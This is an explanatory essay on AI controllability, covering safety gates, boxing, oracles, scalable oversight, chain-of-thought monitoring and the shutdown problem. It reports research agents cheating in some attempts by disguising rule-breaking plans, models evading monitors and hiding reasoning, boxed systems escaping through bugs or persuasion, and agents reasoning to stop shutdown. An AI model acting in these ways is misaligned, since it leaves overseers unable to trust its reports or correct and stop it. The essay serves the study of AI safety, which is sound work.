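In a February 2021 reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge argues that developers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Roman Yampolskiy is much more pessimistic than CSER about whether people can control AI, but he makes the same criticism in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he writes that Alfonseca and colleagues do prove their result, "but only for arbitrary programs".

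CSER also rejects Assumption 2. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do. Engineers could in principle build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and CSER doubts that a system running them indiscriminately would count as superintelligent.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that researchers can prove things about restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that people already use such proofs in safety-critical work like train scheduling. But they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a programming language that can express any computation.

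They may well be right that nobody could work out in advance everything such a system would do, but their answer conflates what a system can compute with what it can affect. Their own proof treats *T* as harmless, however complicated, because *T* runs in isolation. Developers could let a system compute anything and put a small, fixed component between it and the world. They would then need a proof about only that component.

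Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a design like this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and recommend building systems from parts that developers have already proved to have the right property. In their simplest design, a "judge" function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system substitutes a harmless default. For instance, if an image classifier is meant to output a probability, its last step can turn anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The final number will then be between 0 and 1 whatever the rest of the classifier does.

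The design works only if the system is sure to produce an output for the judge to examine, so Melo and colleagues require the system to halt, for example by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps. This matters for AI agents, which call a model repeatedly in a loop. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss harm that builds up over several outputs. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice would be writing the judge. Somebody has to define harm well enough for a machine to recognise it, and computability theory has little to do with how hard that is.

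Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle, because a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, which for 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finite memory is therefore almost no help to anyone who wants to check a real system by exhaustive search.

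### A gate that runs only what it can prove safe

Suppose that a company has an AI assistant that writes small programs to tidy its files, and that the company counts a program as harmful if it ever deletes a payroll record. A gate reads each program before it runs. The gate admits a program if the program contains no delete instructions, or if each delete instruction comes straight after a check that skips it when the file is a payroll record. It refuses all other programs. (Assume that the programs can't rewrite themselves or jump past a check.)

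| Program | Does it delete a payroll record? | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Copies last month's reports to an archive | No | Admits it |
| Deletes old temporary files, with a check before each deletion | No | Admits it |
| Deletes every payroll record | Yes | Refuses it |
| Deletes one named temporary file, without a check | No | Refuses it |
| Searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and deletes the payroll records if it finds one | Nobody knows | Refuses it |
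| Overwrites every payroll record with a blank file | No | Admits it |

The gate always reaches a verdict and never admits a program that deletes a payroll record. This is consistent with the theorem because the gate wrongly refuses some harmless programs, such as the one that deletes a single temporary file. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But the example shows that all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

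The number-searching program adapts an example from Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. The last program in the table shows a different failure, where a sound proof doesn't help because the definition of harm is wrong. The gate applied its rule correctly, but the company forgot that overwriting a file can be as bad as deleting it.

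People already use gates of this kind. Linux's eBPF verifier admits extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must attach a proof of its safety, so the gate only has to check the proof instead of finding one. Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a gate strict enough for a superintelligence would refuse nearly everything worth running. That might be true, but it depends on how many useful programs have proofs that someone can find, which their theorem doesn't cover.

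### What the newer results add

Pérez-Acle's theorem describes in more detail what gates can't do. He assumes that an agent submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rules concern only what a program visibly does, and every verdict must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, could together classify every program correctly.

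The answer is no for each of the three rules he studies, but for somewhat different reasons:

- **Never perform a forbidden action.** A gate can eventually catch every violation by running the program until it acts. But no rulebook can certify all the programs that comply.
- **Never let public output depend on a secret.** No rulebook can identify all the programs that comply, and none can identify all the violators.
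- **Eventually answer every request.** No rulebook is complete on either side here either.

Checkable evidence can establish a verdict for every program in a category only if, for each program, some finite record of its behaviour would settle the matter. A log that records a deletion proves that the program deletes files, but a log with no deletions doesn't rule out a later one. A gate can still certify many individual programs by examining their text, as the file-tidying gate does.

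Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a harmless program that a given sound gate cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gate would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the gate would have certified a harmful program and would not be sound. So the search never succeeds, the program is harmless, and the gate can never certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the gate's code.

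A time limit helps because, if only the first million steps matter, people can run the program for that many steps in an isolated test environment and see what happens. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

To see how often these problems come up, Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long. Only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. A test that ran each program for eight steps caught all the harmful programs of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. A test of 128 steps caught all the harmful programs at every length. He concludes that the obstacle comes mainly from programs written to defeat the gate.

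That is less reassuring for a superintelligence than for random code, since a system trying to get past a gate would write exactly those programs. Such a system could beat a short test by waiting until the test was over, but a gate that admits only what it can prove safe would keep a trick program out. Pérez-Acle also points out that a gate doesn't have to classify every program. It is good enough if it admits every program the users need and no program that is forbidden. If the company in the example needs only copying and checked deletions, its gate already does this, leaving aside the flawed definition of harm.

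*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify every safe general AI system without error and in a reasonable amount of time. The argument assumes that a general AI system must be able to express any computation, and that safety is a property of the system's behaviour on all inputs, so that Rice's theorem applies.

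Gumbau Mezquita accepts Melo and colleagues' point that people can, in principle, exhaustively check a fixed, finite system. He replies that this can take impractically long, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations of hardware. This last claim uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a developer who knows which hardware a system will run on needs a guarantee only for that hardware. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system that rewrites itself may not keep to one configuration. Even so, the overall result does not rule out a gate that gives up completeness, meaning that it may reject some safe systems.

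He also proves that a verifier can go wrong if it looks only at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, since the system could behave well on those and badly on others. This is a fair warning about testing, but he then wrongly claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way. A verifier can also read the program. If a program ignores its input and prints 0, a verifier can prove in one line what it does on infinitely many inputs, without running it.

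*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying a system's safety is "coNP-complete", which makes it difficult but not undecidable. Checking one example of a failure is quick, but ruling out every failure may require an enormous search. The result assumes that the system is flexible enough to follow any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a finite set of inputs, and that the verifier must guarantee safety on every input. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. This doesn't follow, because even if the hardest cases are intractable, developers can deliberately build systems that are easier to check.

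### Boxing and what it costs

Developers can limit what a system is able to reach instead of judging what it will do. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, ask how to build a container for testing a system whose abilities and motives nobody understands yet. They imagine a system that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A sufficiently capable system could do the same, then look for similar bugs in the computer that runs the game, and eventually discover the internet. Developers might therefore have to run unsafe tests to learn whether the system is safe to test.

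Disconnecting the computer from the internet isn't enough, according to Babcock and colleagues. Staff may create connections to get around technical problems, and the system might send signals through radio interference from its hardware. A disconnected system could also tamper with the logs that its developers use to judge it. So the container must protect those logs, include tripwires that the system can't remove, let the developers repeat a test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. The shared software store in OpenAI's July 2026 test violated the last requirement.

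Babcock and colleagues found no software that met all the requirements, but thought developers could build it by combining several layers of protection. They call containment "light" if it takes developers about as much effort as using a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows their work, and "heavy" if it severely limits what they can do with the system. They thought light containment was sufficient for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. They also thought the measures others had proposed for superintelligence were too burdensome for a company with competitors.

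A system might also talk its way out. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a series of experiments and persuaded people to release him, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Other people later got the same result. These were informal games between humans, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real attempt would work, but they show that a human gatekeeper is a weak point. Developers could close this route by allowing the system to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues expect this to be effective, but also to make the system much less useful and harder to study. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes David Chalmers's verdict that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless".

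Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to preserve more of the AI's usefulness. An oracle is a system that can only answer questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that its answers are its only possible way out of the box, and that it would escape if an answer could get it out. They propose two designs.

In a **counterfactual oracle**, people ask a question that later events will settle, such as what a company's share price will be in three months. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automated judge waits for the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is

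$$R = I_E \times S(F,o)$$

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value, and *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. *S* is a scoring rule that makes an honest forecast the best strategy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose that the price is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If the oracle answers 100, it expects a score of −400, but if it answers 120 it expects −800. It therefore does best to give the average. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it never earns a reward for an answer that they see.

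The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction, which may differ from what happens when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where public forecasts affected the results. A company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

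This design also works only for questions that an automated judge can score later, and only if the oracle can't manipulate the judge. For example, people can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they are prepared to test it whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden.

A **low-bandwidth oracle** chooses from a list of answers that its users believe are all safe to read. It must maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones. Suppose users are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires a 10-bit message. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, but the halves may be dangerous together even if each is safe separately. A longer list allows more useful answers, but nobody knows how long a message must be to manipulate its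 reader. Since an oracle only answers questions, neither design would suit an agent whose job is to write and run code.

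## Can people supervise a system more capable than themselves?

If a superintelligence designed a drug or wrote a very large program, somebody would have to judge whether the work was good and whether the system was doing anything it shouldn't. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never be able to do this well enough to be safe. Other researchers are looking for methods that would let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems. They call this scalable oversight, and have started to measure how well the methods work.

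### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy illustrates his four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop |
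| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it calculates that a workout would do the passenger good |

Towards the bottom of the table, a badly worded order does less damage, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy thinks explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine is in charge. He concludes that people can keep control or hand it over, but that "neither option provides control and safety".

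This argument gives too little attention to the two middle rows. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same four kinds of control, but counts only failures of implicit and aligned control as loss of control, because of the problems with the other two. A passenger whose car is heading for a rest stop can still say "No, pull over here, I feel ill." A car that guesses at intentions will sometimes guess wrong, and a superintelligence might make a wrong guess that nobody can undo. That is a real trade-off, but it falls well short of showing that control is impossible.

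### The order "Disobey!"

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy uses the order "Disobey!" to try to prove that complete explicit control is impossible. A system can obey this order only by disobeying, so there is at least one order it cannot follow.

The same reasoning supports a broader claim, that control over arbitrary behaviour is logically impossible for any system. Someone with such control could make a system fit any description of behaviour they wrote down. But they could write "behave in a way that fits none of my descriptions", and no behaviour fits that.

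The argument is valid, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, since it applies just as well to a dog or an employee. An employer who tells an employee "Disobey!" hasn't lost control of the company. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control in a way that avoids the paradox. Under its definition, one system controls another if the first can bring about the states of the world it wants by influencing the second. "Disobey!" doesn't specify a state of the world, so a system's failure to carry it out isn't a loss of control in this sense. People who worry about superintelligence mostly want a few ordinary orders to work, such as "stop", and these aren't contradictory.

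Yampolskiy also quotes a theorem that the "global" control problem has no solution. Even if developers build an advanced AI system and prove that it is safe, somebody else could take a copy, remove whatever makes it safe and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it, or could build an unsafe system from scratch. This is a good reason to doubt that one safe system would make the world safe, but it does not settle whether the original developers can control their own system.

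### Prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy's main case rests on three claims about advanced systems.

The first is that they are **unpredictable**. If people could always predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as intelligent as it is, which by definition they aren't. So people can't predict every decision, but they may not need to. A beginner can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that she will lose and that the grandmaster won't steal her wallet. Supervisors need predictions like the one about the wallet. The proof doesn't rule those out, but it also gives no reason to think they would be easy to make about an unfamiliar kind of mind.

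He also argues that advanced systems are **unexplainable**, because no explanation of a sufficiently complex decision can be both completely accurate and simple enough for people to understand. That seems right, and people already live with simplified explanations from doctors and engineers. The worry is more serious with an advanced system, because the system might write the explanation and leave out the part that matters.

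Finally, he argues that they are **unverifiable**. Any person or program that checks a system may make mistakes, so something else has to check the checker, and so on without end. Nobody can therefore be 100% certain that a system is safe, just as nobody can be 100% certain that a bridge is safe or a mathematical proof is correct.

Yampolskiy has good arguments that complete prediction, explanation and certainty are out of reach. His conclusion that supervision will not be good enough also depends on the premise that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human existence is at stake.

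Engineers don't usually require zero risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that American safety rules call for an aircraft fatality rate below one per 100,000 hours, and for damage to a nuclear reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would also be far better than a one-in-two chance.

Still, small risks add up if people take them repeatedly. Engels and colleagues consider a case where each attempt to oversee a new system has the same probability *p* of failing, and any failure is permanent. The chance that people still have control after *n* attempts is

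$$P(n)=(1-p)^n$$

This falls below one half after 69 attempts if *p* is 1%, and after about 693,000 if *p* is one in a million. Yampolskiy is right that no fixed risk is safe forever, but how long people have depends heavily on the size of the risk.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof lies with people who believe control is possible. He says computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a rigorous argument that AI control is solvable, even in principle.

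This is too strict as a rule for research. The collaboration that settled the fifth busy beaver value worked on one case of a problem known to be unsolvable in general. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce an impossibility proof. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that "impossible" is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. Someone who makes that claim also has a burden of proof.

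Yampolskiy's demand is much more reasonable as a rule for building things. A company that wants to switch on a superintelligence should have to show that it can control the system, and it would not be enough to say that nobody had proved control impossible.

He says he considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Supervision might stop working somewhere between the two. Experiments might help to find that point, but a proof about certainty doesn't.

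### When checking is easier than doing

Supervisors often don't need to be as capable as whoever they supervise, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Very few people could have written the Coq proof of the fifth busy beaver value, but anyone with the software can check it.

Other work is easier to do than to check. An AI agent can write a plausible 50-page forecast of a new tax's economic effects in a few minutes, but economists might need years to find out whether it was right. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. It also cites Kolt, who concludes that human monitoring alone isn't enough because highly capable agents will act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to watch cheaply.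 People could use AI systems as monitors, but these may share the faults of the systems they monitor.

Most methods of scalable oversight are attempts to turn work that people can't check into work that they can.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question while a human judge decides who wins. Developers train both systems to win. The researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

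For example, suppose a company made 1,048,576 payments last year, and one system claims they add up to £50 million. The judge has no time to add them up. The other system says the total is wrong, so the first must give a separate total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to £50 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. The second system picks a half with a wrong total, and the first must divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one payment is left, and the judge looks it up. In all, the judge has to check only 20 small sums and one record.

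Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They treat the judge as a computer that can take only a moderate number of steps (formally, a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). If one system gives this judge a solution to check, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether three colours are enough for a map. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

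PSPACE includes questions like "Can White force a win from here?" in large board games. To check an answer directly, the judge would have to consider every reply Black might make, and every reply to those. In a debate, one side plays White's best moves, the other plays Black's, and the judge only has to check the final position. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

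The analogy assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final small step. Human judges make mistakes, and many important disputes can't be divided as neatly as a list of payments. Engels and colleagues add that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions might be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that in experiments, weak language models could judge strong ones under some conditions, but not when the gap in capability became too large.

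*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, prover-verifier games and recursive reward modelling as other proposals along these lines. In recursive reward modelling, developers train models to predict human preferences and use those models to give feedback to others, so that each generation of judges helps to train a more capable one.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a substitute in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large one plays the part of the superintelligence. The experiment goes as follows:

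1. Train the small model on correct answers and record its score.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong score}-\text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak score}}$$

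If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 72% after learning from it, and the large model could have scored 80%, then the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it could have despite the poor supervision.

The large models usually did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and added a term to the training objective that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. This is probably because a large model has already learned a lot from its earlier training, so it can pick up which task to do even from labels with many errors.

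This is encouraging, but random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones. If human supervisors always approve of a certain kind of lie, a strong model can learn to tell it. Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the PGR, and people won't have those for work that only a superintelligence can do.

### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the supervision. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a player rated 400 points below another should win about one game in 11.

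Engels and colleagues also gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini, based on how often it won in each role. They then fitted a simple curve relating skill in each role to general ability. The curve is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again when extra intelligence no longer helps, as with two perfect tic-tac-toe players. They used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard.

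| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with other players who the hidden enemy is, and vote that player out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | 9.4% |

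Most of Debate's large lead over the other three games comes from the scoring. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance, and oversight at this gap mostly fails in all four games.

The slopes of the lines are more informative than the success rates. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdini more than it helped Guard. But stronger Houdinis were also more likely to produce faults that worked as intended, and when Engels and colleagues looked only at those, the stronger models' faults were no harder to spot. So there is probably no single law for how oversight scales, and developers have some freedom to choose arrangements that favour the supervisor. But they can't assume that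 success in one kind of task carries over to another.

The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. People use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. A chain of four steps that each work 90% of the time works about 66% of the time. In their model, more steps help only when the game favours the Guard at equal ability, and a single step is best when it favours the Houdini.

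These numbers are rough. The researchers simulated only single steps and calculated the rest, assuming that the steps don't affect one another. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and the models are now old. A superintelligence might also be much more than 400 points ahead, and the estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows, though Debate's levels off at about 50%.

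There doesn't seem to be a published replication. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a different approach, using several weaker overseers to restrain a stronger agent. The method keeps adjusting how cautious the agent has to be so that violations stay near a preset rate. With a target of 10%, the rate was 9.7% on programming tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. This is good evidence that weak overseers can limit frequent, visible misbehaviour. But the guarantee assumes that someone can see exactly how much harm was done after every step, and the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, which are the main concern with a superintelligence.

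### Automated alignment research

If people can't keep up with the AI systems they supervise, AI might do some of the research on how to supervise such systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a first attempt in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 97% in five days, compared with the 23% that human researchers had reached in seven.

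*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea that August to ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and making things up. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents had up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

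The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

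The contest favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when given a human researcher's idea to start from. But all the agents had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that agents could do without human ideas.

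A bigger problem for the question of supervision is that a strong model was fixing much weaker ones. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), so it provides little evidence about larger gaps.

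The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some they disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the researchers warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

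*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI doing it doesn't sabotage its work. Irving, who proposed debate, is a co-author. Much alignment research involves vague questions with no benchmark, where neither people nor agents can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Both could miss the same errors, and developers might then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system.

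Ordinary audits can already fail to detect misalignment. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow or widen this gap. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so companies could afford far more checking. But the agents produced far more methods than people could have rerun and inspected.

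### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it may help a weaker supervisor, because a bad plan can be easier to notice in writing than to infer from thousands of actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident also relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out why they had attacked.

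Researchers knew that chain-of-thought monitoring might stop working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends more work on the method but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Guan, Wang and colleagues add in *Monitoring Monitorability* that larger models or changes in training or data might make it less reliable. One reason for optimism was that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which OpenAI welcomed in the post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

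That reassurance is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

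Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problem that each model can solve without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its estimate too high. If the increase is even partly real, supervisors who read Astra's written reasoning will miss more of what it works out.

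Monitoring still works to some extent. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to, but monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions generally caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else, so it thinks the risk is mostly limited to misbehaviour that requires little reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees, arguing that a model could write down its reasoning for only the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan.

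OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and less likely to break security and safety restrictions. This may well be true, but as the same commentary points out, some of the evidence comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which is now less reliable. OpenAI has since added a note to the system card saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

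It isn't clear why monitoring got harder. OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability, but *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the change is too large for capability to explain fully. Another possible cause is a design that runs text through some of the model's layers more than once, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI makes limited use of this design in Astra and believes the effect has been small. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

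If a design choice caused the decline, companies could agree to avoid it, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has called for an industry standard. If greater capability caused it, the method will keep getting worse as models improve. The system card says that after a few more declines like this one, OpenAI would probably be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is looking into alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether they will be enough.

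## Can a system be built to accept correction and shutdown?

Noticing that a system has gone wrong is only useful if people can then correct it or switch it off. A capable system may have reasons to prevent this, since it can't achieve most goals once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether people could design a system that doesn't have those reasons. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, which includes at least four things:

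- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Programmers could penalise the system for lying or for blocking access to the shutdown button. But a system with a reason to mislead them would then look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather have a system that never has such a reason.

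### The shutdown problem

To make this precise, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses whatever action has the highest expected number. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function that does the following:

1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
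3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It makes the agent build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal task.

The second and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 3 for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button. If the agent does nothing about the button, its expected score is 6.5. If it can give up 1 point to make sure nobody presses the button, it scores 9, so it does that. The programmers could raise the score for shutting down to 20, but then the agent would score higher if people pressed the button, and it might do something alarming to make them press it.

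### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a way to balance the two cases, called utility indifference. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent's utility function is

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

Here *U<sub>N</sub>* scores the normal task, *U<sub>S</sub>* scores how well the agent shuts down, and *a*<sub>1</sub> is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The extra term is

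$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]$$

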